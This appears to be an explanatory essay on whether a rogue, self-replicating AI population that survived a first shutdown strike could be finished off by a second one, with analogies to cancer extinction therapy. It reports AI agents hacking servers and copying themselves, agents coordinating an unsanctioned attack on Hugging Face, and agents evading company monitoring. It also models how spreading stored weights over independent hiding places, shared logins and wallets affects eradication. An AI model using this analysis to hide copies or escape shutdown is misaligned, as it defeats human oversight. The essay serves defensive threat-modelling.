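# Whether a rogue AI population that survives an attack would be small and low in diversity

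## What extinction therapy assumes about survivors

Extinction therapy is a strategy in cancer medicine for tumours that no single drug can cure. Doctors give a first treatment that kills most of the cancer cells, then switch to different treatments aimed at the remaining cells without waiting to see whether the tumour grows back. The reasoning comes from ecology, where a species reduced to a small, uniform and scattered population can die out from a disturbance that would have had little effect on it before.

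The same reasoning might apply to AI systems that run and copy themselves without permission. If defenders shut down most of them in one coordinated action, the survivors might be few and similar enough for a second, different action to eliminate them. Nobody appears to have applied extinction therapy to this problem in print, so an answer has to draw on cancer theory, population genetics, experiments in which AI systems copy themselves, models of AI populations, and the history of other software that people have tried to wipe out. Some of that evidence is measured, some is modelled, and much of the rest is inferred by analogy.

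### From species extinctions to tumours

Gatenby, Zhang and Brown proposed extinction therapy for cancers that have spread through the body in *First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer* (2019). Their main example is metastatic prostate cancer, which still kills nearly every patient even though doctors have many effective drugs for it. The number of cancer cells explains much of this. A gram of tumour can hold up to a billion cells, and many metastatic cancers weigh well over 100 grams in all. Among that many cells, some will often be resistant to a drug before the patient first takes it.

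Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose the patient can bear. Gatenby and colleagues compare this to the impact that ended the dinosaurs, and they mean it as a warning. The impact also destroyed many other species, and the drugs likewise harm the patient's normal cells, which limits how aggressively a doctor can treat a tumour.

Some 99% of all species that ever existed are extinct, and most of them died out one at a time, in background extinctions. Gatenby and colleagues see a common pattern in these extinctions. One or more large disturbances, the "first strike", reduce a big, varied and widespread species to a small remnant with little genetic diversity and a broken-up range. Smaller disturbances, the "second strikes", then kill off the remnant. Artzy-Randrup, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, add that the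 disturbance that finishes a species nearly always differs from the one that reduced it, and would often have had very little effect while the population was large.

The heath hen, a large chicken-like bird, was common along the east coast of North America when European settlers arrived. Hunting and habitat loss had left only 50 birds by 1870, all on the island of Martha's Vineyard. Local people protected them, and by 1915 there were about 2,000. Then a fire destroyed part of the breeding area, several winters were unusually harsh, and a poultry disease appeared. The last heath hen died in 1932.

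The run of bad luck that killed off the heath hen came when there were forty times as many birds as at the species' low point of 50 in 1870. The birds all still lived on one island and all descended from those 50, so they had presumably not regained any genetic variety the species had lost by then. We can't tell from this case how much small numbers, genetic similarity and living in one place each contributed to the extinction. But it suggests that a population can recover a good deal in size and still be easy to destroy.

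To apply the pattern to a patient, a doctor has to do two unusual things: stop relying on a drug that is still working well, and keep treating when no tumour is visible, without being able to see whether the treatment is having any effect. In prostate cancer, doctors typically continue hormone therapy until the tumour grows again. Gatenby and colleagues argue that once the blood marker PSA has returned to normal, more hormone therapy will kill few cells, because those still alive are resistant. By the time a relapse is visible, the next drug has to work against a large population again. They would instead add a second hormone drug, abiraterone, for 12 weeks at the low point, followed by six cycles of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel.

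The later drugs must work differently from the first, so that whatever protected the survivors does not protect them again, but they need not be strong enough to shrink a large tumour. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* (West, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes a schedule in which doctors stop the first strike as soon as the disease becomes undetectable, then give a sequence of other drugs, each for perhaps 45 to 90 days. In mathematical models, the best time for the first switch is when the tumour is near its smallest.

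### The clinical record

The best precedent for extinction therapy is the treatment of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, though that treatment was developed without the theory. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Chen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies at St. Jude in which fewer than 10% of patients reached long-term remission or cure in 1962–1966, and more than 90% did in 2000–2017.

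Treatment now comes in phases. The first, "induction", combines drugs over four to six weeks and brings 95% of patients into complete remission, meaning that doctors no longer find signs of the disease. Patients then get several months of "consolidation", with drugs that attack the cells in other ways, and two to three years of "maintenance" at lower doses. Gatenby and colleagues interpret induction as a first strike and the later phases as a series of second strikes, as do Chen and colleagues.

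The theory fits these treatment phases well, but theorists matched it to them afterwards. Doctors developed the phases through decades of clinical trials, during which they also adopted new drugs and learned to give several at once, which slows resistance by itself. The cure rates show that treating the disease again during remission is part of a treatment that works, but not that it works because the surviving cells are low in diversity. Chen and colleagues illustrate that step with a conceptual drawing, not with measurements from patients.

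Trials designed around the theory are recent and small. Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, list three: one in rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, which began recruiting in 2020 and was due to run until 2026; one in prostate cancer, planned for 2022 to 2027; and one in breast cancer, which began in 2024. Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (September 2026), in *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, add a multi-institution trial in metastatic Ewing sarcoma and a second breast cancer trial. They call extending the strategy to widespread breast cancer an unproven hypothesis and say there is no clinical evidence yet that it can eradicate the disease.

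The closest thing to a result in Soyano and colleagues' review is SERENA-6, a breast cancer trial in which doctors changed drugs when a blood test detected a resistance mutation, without waiting for a scan to show growth. After 24 months, 29.7% of these patients were alive without progression, against 5.4% in the comparison group. The review describes this as a first strike and a second strike. That seems generous, since the second drug came only after resistance had appeared, and it delayed progression but did not cure the cancer. The trial is better evidence for switching drugs early than for extinction therapy.

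### Rogue AI populations

A *rogue AI population* is a set of AI systems that run without authorisation and can add more running systems to the set. A *running copy* is one active AI system that can act and help to add others. It corresponds to the cancer cell in extinction therapy, and a population's size is its number of running copies. A *stored copy* is a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run), saved somewhere but not running, with or without tools and memory. Stored copies do not count towards size, although someone could start them later.

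A *strike* is a coordinated action that quickly removes many running copies or the resources they depend on. The first strike shrinks the population, and the second is a different action aimed at the survivors.

No public report so far describes anything that meets this definition and sustains itself. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut 2026, written in October) distinguishes four kinds of event. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

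Sourbut's running example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), placed three incidents from that summer at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. In these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke through boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation.

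That is serious, but a self-sustaining population would require much more. Its copies would have to run where their developer could not simply turn them off, find and keep computing power, and start new copies at least as fast as old ones disappeared. No known population has done this, so no one has been able to attack one and count the survivors.

### Five assumptions about the survivors

A second strike on the survivors is a good plan only if they are few, have little useful variation, recover slowly, are endangered by their small numbers alone, and are not protected from the second strike by having survived the first. Writing on cancer usually presents these conditions together, as parts of one downward spiral. But they rest on different reasons, and some could hold for software while others fail.

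A treatment that killed 99.9% of the cells in a 100-gram tumour could still leave a hundred million. Ecologists use the term *minimum viable population* for the size below which extinction becomes inevitable, and Gatenby and colleagues apply it to each isolated cluster of cells in a treated cancer, not to the total in the body. The assumption is therefore about both how many survivors there are and how isolated they are. A hundred thousand running copies of an AI that could all replace one another's losses would be a very different target from the same number split into a thousand groups with no contact.

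Variation matters because it makes *evolutionary rescue* possible, in which a declining population escapes extinction because a variant that can grow in the new conditions spreads. That variant may already exist when the strike comes (*standing variation*) or may arise afterwards (*new variation*). A small remnant usually has little of either, because the strike has removed many existing variants, chance removes more as the remaining lineages die out, and fewer cells produce fewer new mutations. This argument depends on mutations being rare. In the standard settings of the model by Patil and colleagues, a cell acquires resistance to a given drug at a rate of 2.5 in a million per day. An AI system that can deliberately change its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights (*self-modification*) is not limited to such a rate.

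There are two reasons to expect a tumour to recover slowly. First, resistance often slows growth, because a cell that uses energy to pump out a drug has less left for dividing. Patil and colleagues assume that, without treatment or crowding, sensitive cells have a net growth rate of 0.9 per day and resistant cells 0.4, so the survivors double in about 1.7 days, compared with about 0.8 for the original cells. Second, a small population may grow more slowly per member, which is called the *Allee effect*. New blood vessels grow towards a cluster of cancer cells only if it sends out a strong enough signal, and a small cluster may not do so.

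But survivors may also recover quickly. Soyano and colleagues describe *competitive release*, in which killing the sensitive cells leaves the resistant ones with less competition for space and nutrients, so they multiply faster than before. They regard its role in breast cancer as a hypothesis. If it is right, a hard first strike helps the survivors grow just when they are supposed to be weak. Surviving copies of an AI system may not be weakened at all. A copy that escaped because it was on a server the defenders had missed would work as well as before.

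A small population can also die out without a second strike. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues explain one reason by comparing births and deaths to coin flips. The flips average out in a large population, but a short run of bad ones can wipe out a very small one. Bad conditions, such as a drop in blood flow, add to the risk, particularly when there is only one group and no others elsewhere in better conditions. An Allee effect makes matters worse, and a *strong* one means that a population below a critical size shrinks even without further attack. These effects reinforce one another in what conservation biologists call an extinction vortex.

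Experiments support some of this. Gatenby and colleagues point out that the chance of a tumour forming in mice depends directly on how many cancer cells researchers inject. They also cite osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mainly affects young people. About 80% of patients developed lethal metastases within two years of surgery alone, and adding chemotherapy after surgery cut that to as low as 10%. They suggest that nearly all the patients had tiny colonies of cancer cells elsewhere in the body, that some of these died out unaided, and that chemotherapy pushed many of the others below the threshold. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the patients fared, because the colonies were too small to observe.

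The last assumption, about protection against the second strike, may be the most important. Suppose, as Soyano and colleagues do in an illustration, that one cell in a million resists drug A and one in a million resists drug B. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, one cell in a trillion resists both. A 100-gram tumour holds up to a hundred billion cells, so it would contain at most 0.1 such cells on average, and usually none. But if a single mechanism, such as a pump that expels both drugs, causes both kinds of resistance, the same tumour would contain up to a hundred thousand cells that neither drug can kill.

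*Cross-resistance* is a trait that protects against both strikes. Patil and colleagues start their model with a million sensitive cells, 100 resistant to each drug and none resistant to both. They say extinction would be highly improbable if some cells resisted both. Soyano and colleagues warn that resistance to one drug may not be independent of resistance to another in real tumours. Some mutations raise the overall mutation rate, and cells can also change their behaviour without mutating, in ways that protect against several drugs.

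*Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (2026), a simulation study, found that two successive strikes did better than both drugs at once when there was cross-resistance, meaning that resistance to one drug also protected cells against the other. This comparison does not establish how often either treatment would succeed. Something like cross-resistance could also occur with AI systems, since a running copy that survives the first strike because nobody knew where it was may well be just as hard to find the second time.

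All five assumptions concern the size of the remnant, its diversity, or both. The relevant diversity is *functional diversity*, meaning differences between copies that change which strikes they survive. A difference in file names, for example, doesn't count if the copies have the same weaknesses.

In a tumour, size and diversity are hard to separate, because cell division produces both new cells and the errors that make some of them different. In software, the two can change independently. A rogue AI population can restore its numbers by exact copying without adding variety, which leaves a *clonal population*, one descended from a single original by copying, without mixing between lineages. It can also add variety by self-modification, without making new copies. The survivors of a strike could therefore be many and nearly identical, in which case one well-chosen second strike might remove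 them all, or few and so different that no single action would reach every one.

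## How many copies survive and how fast numbers return

A strike that stops 9,900 of 10,000 running copies leaves 100 running, and it may also leave files of the model's weights. These might be in a rented storage account, on the disk of a server that no longer runs a copy, or on a public download site. Any one of these files is enough to restart the population, so the number of copies still running is a poor guide to whether the strike worked.

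### Running copies, stored copies and public weights

Most of the shutdown tools that companies are building act on running copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that blocks the logins an agent needs for its work. These tools stop agents only on systems the defender controls, and they delete nothing elsewhere. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence. In principle, such chips could stop a running copy that depended on them even if nobody knew where it was, but its weights would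 still be on a disk.

To remove a privately stored copy, defenders have to find the account or device that holds it. In practice, they can't remove publicly released weights, because anyone who has downloaded them still has a copy after a website takes them down. The table below is based on reasoning about how each kind of strike works, not on tests.

| Strike | Running copies | Private stored copies | Public weights |
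| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing agents or cancelling their logins | Stops those on systems the defender controls | No effect, unless the same logins protect the storage | No effect |
| Cutting power or chip access at a data centre | Stops those at that site | Files stay on disk | No effect |
| Shutting down the internet | Most keep running but struggle to spread | Files survive but are hard to reach | New downloads stop, old ones survive |
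| Seizing machines and storage accounts | Stops those the defender finds | Removes those the defender finds | No effect on other people's downloads |

Public weights matter here because the best evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes from public models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research in which agents broke into test servers and set up working copies there. In most successful runs the agent copied the weights from the machine it was on, but in some it downloaded them from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. If a rogue AI population is based on a public model, deleting its files removes only what the public doesn't have, such as the copies' memories and any tools they have built.

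A population based on a company's secret model would depend much more on its own private files, and might have few of them, because somebody or something must first get the weights out of the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both require two people to approve any access to the weights, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

Stored copies of a rogue AI resemble weed seeds. Spraying a field kills the growing weeds, but seeds in the soil sprout the next year. Dormant tumour cells, which have stopped dividing, are similar. Many chemotherapy drugs attack cells as they divide, so dormant cells can survive treatment and cause a relapse years later. In both cases, the number of growing plants or dividing cells can fall close to zero while the population is in no real danger.

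A seed sprouts by itself when the soil is warm and wet enough, but a file does nothing until a person, a running copy or an automatic program loads it onto a suitable machine. This helps defenders. If a strike stopped every running copy and every program that could restart them, and no human wanted the system back, the remaining files would stay inert. When the weights are public, though, defenders can hardly count on nobody wanting the system back. Seeds also age and rot, whereas a file stays exact for as long as the storage lasts, and a running copy can duplicate it in minutes.

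### The chance of destroying every stored copy

If *m* private copies are stored in separate hiding places and each survives the strike independently with probability *q*, the strike destroys all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. If there are 20 copies and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one, *q* is 0.1 and the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 50 copies, it is about 0.5%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 20, defenders would need a chance of more than 99.7% of finding each one.

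Real hiding places are unlikely to be so independent. Suppose all 20 copies are in one storage account, which defenders again have a 90% chance of finding. On average two copies still survive, but the chance of destroying everything rises from 12% to 90%, because the copies survive or disappear together. If they are split evenly among four accounts, the chance is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

So defenders should care about the number of independent hiding places, which may be much lower than the number of files. Shared logins reduce it just as shared storage does. Twenty accounts with 20 different providers amount to one hiding place if a single file lists all the passwords and defenders obtain it. If they obtain such a list with probability *s*, and otherwise must search for each copy separately, they destroy everything with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)^*m*. When *s* is one half, the 12%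 chance of destroying everything in the first example rises to 56%.

Copying may itself leave such leads. In the Palisade experiments, each agent obtained the login details of the machine it copied the model to, so investigators who seized one machine might have been able to follow the chain to the next.

A lack of independence between searches can also hurt defenders, because a second search may find fewer than 90% of the stored copies that the first one missed. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its AI monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. If every attack had had a one-in-three chance of detection on each run, fewer than 2% would have escaped all ten, so detection evidently depended much more on the attack than on luck. If searches for stored copies are similar, repeating a failed search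 will achieve little. The number of files may meanwhile have grown, since any running copy that survived the strike can make more.

### Additions and losses

After the strike, the number of running copies changes by additions minus losses. Suppose each running copy adds *a* new ones per day on average, and defenders, breakdowns and unpaid bills remove copies at a rate of *r* per copy per day. If *N* is the number of running copies, then

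d*N*/d*t* = (*a* − *r*)*N*,

and the population doubles every ln 2/(*a* − *r*) days. When *r* is larger than *a*, it shrinks.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the same condition in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, which analyses AI systems that would earn the money for their own upkeep. They write that a line of copies persists when new copies start faster than existing ones are taken down. They treat this as the third of four stages towards full independence. At the second stage, an agent can cover its own costs, but shutting down the one machine it runs on stops it, however much money it has.

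The condition also determines how quickly defenders must stop copies to keep the population from growing. If the population would double every three hours without interference, they would have to stop each copy within about 4.3 hours of its start, on average. If it would double once a day, they would have about 35 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. If defenders took 10 days on average to remove a copy, a population that would otherwise double every 24 hours would still double about every 28 hours.

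That is the ordinary pace. Defenders would be faster after a first strike because they would be looking for copies, but how much faster is unclear. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the US congressman's website, the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face operated unchecked on the internet for four days. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert that early would meet the deadline for copies on OpenAI's own systems, but the monitoring would do little about copies on servers that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

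The equation also gives every new copy equal weight, but copies that start in a place defenders are already clearing are less useful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested this at Shanghai AI Laboratory by giving 21 AI model variants the job of keeping an online service available on a cluster, a group of machines under one management system. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service. To succeed, the agent had to notice that the number of instances was falling and set up a separate deployment that the process was not shrinking.

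Eighteen of the 21 variants launched new copies in at least some runs, and six did so in every run. But many kept adding copies to the shrinking deployment, and the process shrinking it removed those too. Fourteen variants never completed the move to a separate deployment, including Mistral Small 3.1, which launched new copies in every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the move most often, in 70% of its runs.

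These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But the test was much easier than escaping a real strike, since the agents had permission to start services on the cluster and never had to leave it. Liu and colleagues report no elapsed times, so their results can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The results do show that a population can add copies quickly without becoming any harder to wipe out. In the equation, a new copy should therefore count only if it is likely to outlast the next sweep.

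### Replication speeds in tests

Air and colleagues provide the most useful measurements of speed, from more than 1,000 runs. In the basic test, an agent on one server was told to break into a second server, copy a model and its tools there, and start the copy. The run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Agent | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
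| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, copying a Qwen model | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4, copying a Qwen model | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4, copying a Qwen model | 36 | 6% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B. Their results show how well a strong agent can copy a model, but the agents did not replicate themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did far better than Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

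The percentages leave out the many runs in which the agent refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Leaving these runs out seems right here, because copies that refused to replicate would not form a rogue AI population.

For the most realistic test, the researchers rented four servers from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first server and did not intervene after that. It broke into the second server and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the test. They say one replication usually takes 30 to 60 minutes.

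A doubling time has to allow for failures. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeed, the population grows by a third each hour and doubles in about 2.4 hours. With a success rate of 19%, it doubles in about four hours, so three hours is a fair round figure for growth under test conditions. If about one in 34 attempts succeeded, the population would double once a day.

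A population has to double about 6.6 times to grow from 100 copies to 10,000. That takes about 20 hours if it doubles every three hours, and about 6.6 days if it doubles once a day.

The number of survivors affects these times less than one might expect. If the strike left one running copy instead of 100, the population would need another 6.6 doublings to return to 10,000. Stopping 99.99% of the copies instead of 99% would therefore give defenders another 20 hours at the faster rate, or 6.6 days at the slower one. If the strike stopped every running copy but missed a file, recovery would take as long as it would from one running copy, counted from when someone or something runs the file.

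Three hours is close to the fastest these models could manage, because the researchers made most of the job easy. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences companies normally use, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. It kept login details where real web applications rarely keep them. It also had the right chips and enough disk space, and the agent already knew its address. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips and that the agent can both reach and break into, but they did not test that step.

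The bound does not apply to every future model. Air and colleagues did not train any model for replication or tune their set-up to a particular one, and the models in the table are now several generations old. Even so, no population could keep doubling every three hours for long. After four days, 32 doublings would turn one copy into more than four billion, and the population would run out of machines well before then.

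### Chips, access and money

Storing a model costs very little compared with running it. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which cost about $2.40 a month to store at common cloud prices of roughly two cents per gigabyte per month. Running the model takes two H100 chips, which Air and colleagues price at $5–8 an hour, or roughly $3,700–5,800 a month. A rogue AI population could therefore store a thousand copies for less than it costs to run one.

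The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs a single A100 chip, which costs $1–2 an hour. If each running copy had its own chip, 100 copies would cost $2,400–4,800 a day, and 10,000 would cost $240,000–480,000. One chip can serve several agents at once, which would lower the cost per copy, but agents sharing a machine would all stop if an attack hit that machine.

Under Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, an agent's expected income must at least cover the cost of running the model, its tools, computing and storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for one A100 for a week at the lowest price, $168.

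Other evidence on earnings is mixed. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues could cite a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects to a professional standard. By November, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. But making a profit takes more than doing good work. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs.

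How the copies hold their money also affects what a strike can do. If each has its own cryptocurrency wallet, defenders have to deal with them one by one. If they share a wallet, whoever controls it can stop the whole population from paying for anything, including storage. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to appear first, because they let the person who launched the agents collect the profits. That person would be a weak point for the population, but might also restore it from a stored copy after a strike.

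A population that steals its computing power pays no rent, but it needs machines it can break into. Air and colleagues note that only a small share of internet-facing servers now have suitable chips. A shortage of machines mostly slows the last part of regrowth. Suppose the population initially doubles every three hours, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of machines already taken. With 20,000 suitable machines, it grows from 100 to 10,000 in about 23 hours, compared with 20 hours if machines were unlimited. With 10,500 machines it takes about 33 hours, and with fewer than 10,000 it never reaches that size.

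Regrowth therefore depends a good deal on whether the first strike removes the machines or only the copies on them. If defenders wipe the servers without repairing their weaknesses, the survivors could return to machines that other copies had already broken into, with less competition for them than before. This resembles the competitive release that Soyano and colleagues describe in tumours. If defenders repair the servers, the survivors can regrow only on other machines they find.

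The need for expensive chips may not last, however. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, much smaller than most of those in the Palisade tests, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. In October Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach the level needed for replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

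A population of this kind would have no central point to shut off, but it might take days to double. At three days per doubling, it would need about 20 days to grow from 100 copies to 10,000. Defenders would therefore have far more time between strikes, although they would also have to search many more places.

### How hard a population would be to shut down

In 2024 Clymer, Wijk and Barnes argued in METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that rogue AI agents could spread over many small, hidden clusters of computers, and that authorities would struggle to shut them all down. As with stored copies, the population would survive if defenders missed even one cluster.

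METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

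Surviving for weeks was difficult for the agents, 80,000 Hours explains, because a rogue agent would have to keep its logins working, start backup copies and communicate with them, all without leaving anything suspicious in the network monitoring, cloud logs or billing records. A single serious mistake could expose it, and the agents made obvious ones. Their judgement was also poor. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a misaligned model could operate for a few days, or at most weeks, before the company caught it.

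METR's two positions are compatible because one concerns agents inside a company and the other concerns agents outside it. In the 2026 study, the company owned the machines, kept the records and could cancel every login. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered agents that had already left the company and might be running on computers owned by thousands of people who didn't know the agents were there. A first attack on copies inside a company might well leave none running, but the 2026 finding provides very little evidence about how many would survive outside.

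It may also be out of date. METR published it in May and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face became public that summer.

At the other extreme, an AI has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, considers three last-resort measures for this case. Vermeer chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

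One way to attack a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables running copies and the machines they need. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect by an amount nobody can predict, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. The AI might also recover from backups, and humanity would then still have to deal with it after wrecking its own infrastructure.

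The second measure is to shut down the internet. In the growth equation, this would reduce additions but barely increase losses. Vermeer says it would contain the AI but not eradicate it, and people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet. He also doubts that a shutdown is feasible, because networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 places, more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned, and private connections bypass many of these. The most practical version would target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, which is long enough for a hundredfold increase at the faster rate. A capable AI might also use the numerical addresses directly.

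Vermeer's third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. Some would spread and use up computing power, leaving fewer machines for the rogue AI to spread to. Others would hunt for its copies and remove them. This is the only one of the three options aimed directly at eradication. Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work than the other two, partly because the hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But such systems do not exist, and their makers might lose control of them too.

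Overall, he concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. But he assumes an extremely capable opponent that can function without human maintainers and threatens the survival of governments. A rogue AI population of a few thousand copies on rented and stolen servers would be a much easier target, though a harder one than the agents METR studied inside companies.

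Nobody has estimated what fraction of such a population a strike would remove. Vermeer deliberately leaves out the more local measures that defenders would probably use, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network. He suggests that these measures would be preferable wherever defenders can identify specific targets, and that governments could act faster and more effectively if they had agreed on a plan beforehand. Even with a plan, a strike would reach only the copies that defenders had located.

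## Whether small numbers endanger software

Small animal populations die out for five main reasons: individuals die by chance, relatives mate, harmful mutations build up, a single disaster can hit every member, and animals that depend on a group lose its help. The explainer *Stochastic extinction* distinguishes changes in the environment, which can threaten even a large population, from chance variation in births, deaths and inheritance, which matters mostly in a small one. A rogue AI population with 20 running copies left would face only some of these dangers.

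### Inbreeding and copying errors

Inbreeding harms animals because many damaging gene variants have their full effect only in an animal that inherits them from both parents, which happens more often when the parents are related. *Strongly deleterious mutations are a primary determinant of extinction risk* reports simulations of populations with room for about 25 or 50 animals and attributes much of the danger from inbreeding to the most harmful of these variants. Running copies of an AI do not mate, so inbreeding has no counterpart in software.

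Cancer cells do not mate either, but they still accumulate harmful mutations. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues point out that these mutations are harder to eliminate from a small population that reproduces without mating. If the last undamaged lineage dies out by chance, two cells with different mutations cannot combine their undamaged genes to restore it.

Software avoids accumulating copying errors through error checking. A program can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compare it with the fingerprint of the original. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that a randomly damaged file would match is about one in 10^77. The thousandth copy of a model's weights can therefore be identical to the first.

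Errors get through when no program checks for them. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes a fault in Microsoft Word that randomly corrupted macro viruses, which are small programs inside documents, and produced thousands of variants. A variant could still spread if the one command that copied it was intact. A hash also protects only the files it covers. The notes a running copy writes for itself can fill up with mistakes because there is no correct version to compare them with. Restarting from the original weights would clear these mistakes, but also whatever the copy had learned.

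### Chance losses

A running copy can also stop for reasons unrelated to the others, such as a server fault. Let *b* be the rate at which each running copy adds new ones and *d* the rate at which each one stops (*a* and *r* in the earlier growth equation). If *b* is larger than *d*, the population grows on average, but a lone survivor might stop before adding another copy.

Let *x* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually stop. The first thing to happen is either that the copy stops, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or that it adds another, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). If it adds another, there are two lines, and the chance that both die out is *x*². So

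*x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)]*x*².

This rearranges to (*bx* − *d*)(*x* − 1) = 0, which has the solutions *x* = 1 and *x* = *d*/*b*. When *b* is larger than *d*, the correct solution is *d*/*b*, because the probability that the line has already died out starts at zero and can only rise as far as the smaller solution. If *n* copies survive and their fates are independent, all their lines die out with probability

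(*d*/*b*)^*n*.

*Single-cell mutational burden distributions in birth-death processes* (2023) gives the same result for cells in a population with no upper limit on its size.

| *d*/*b* | 1 survivor | 5 survivors | 20 survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% |

A ratio of 0.8 would require a strong defence. If a population would otherwise double once a day, defenders would have to stop each copy after about 43 hours on average. If they took 10 days, as companies typically do to detect an intruder, the ratio would be 0.14, and five survivors would die out by chance in about one in 16,000 cases.

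The danger also falls quickly as the population grows, because each doubling squares the probability of extinction. If defenders remove copies at 0.8 times the rate new ones start, growing from 5 copies to 10 cuts that probability from 33% to 11%. Chance losses therefore matter only when a handful of copies survive and defenders remove copies almost as fast as new ones start.

If defenders remove copies faster than new ones are made, the population eventually dies out, and its size affects only how long that takes. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) gives an approximate average time of ln *n*/(*d* − *b*), where *n* is the number of copies, *d* is the rate at which each is removed, and *b* is the rate at which each makes new copies. With *d* at 0.5 per day and *b* at 0.4, 10,000 copies would last about 92 days. A strike that stopped 99% of them would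 leave 100, which would last about 46 days.

### Losses that many copies share

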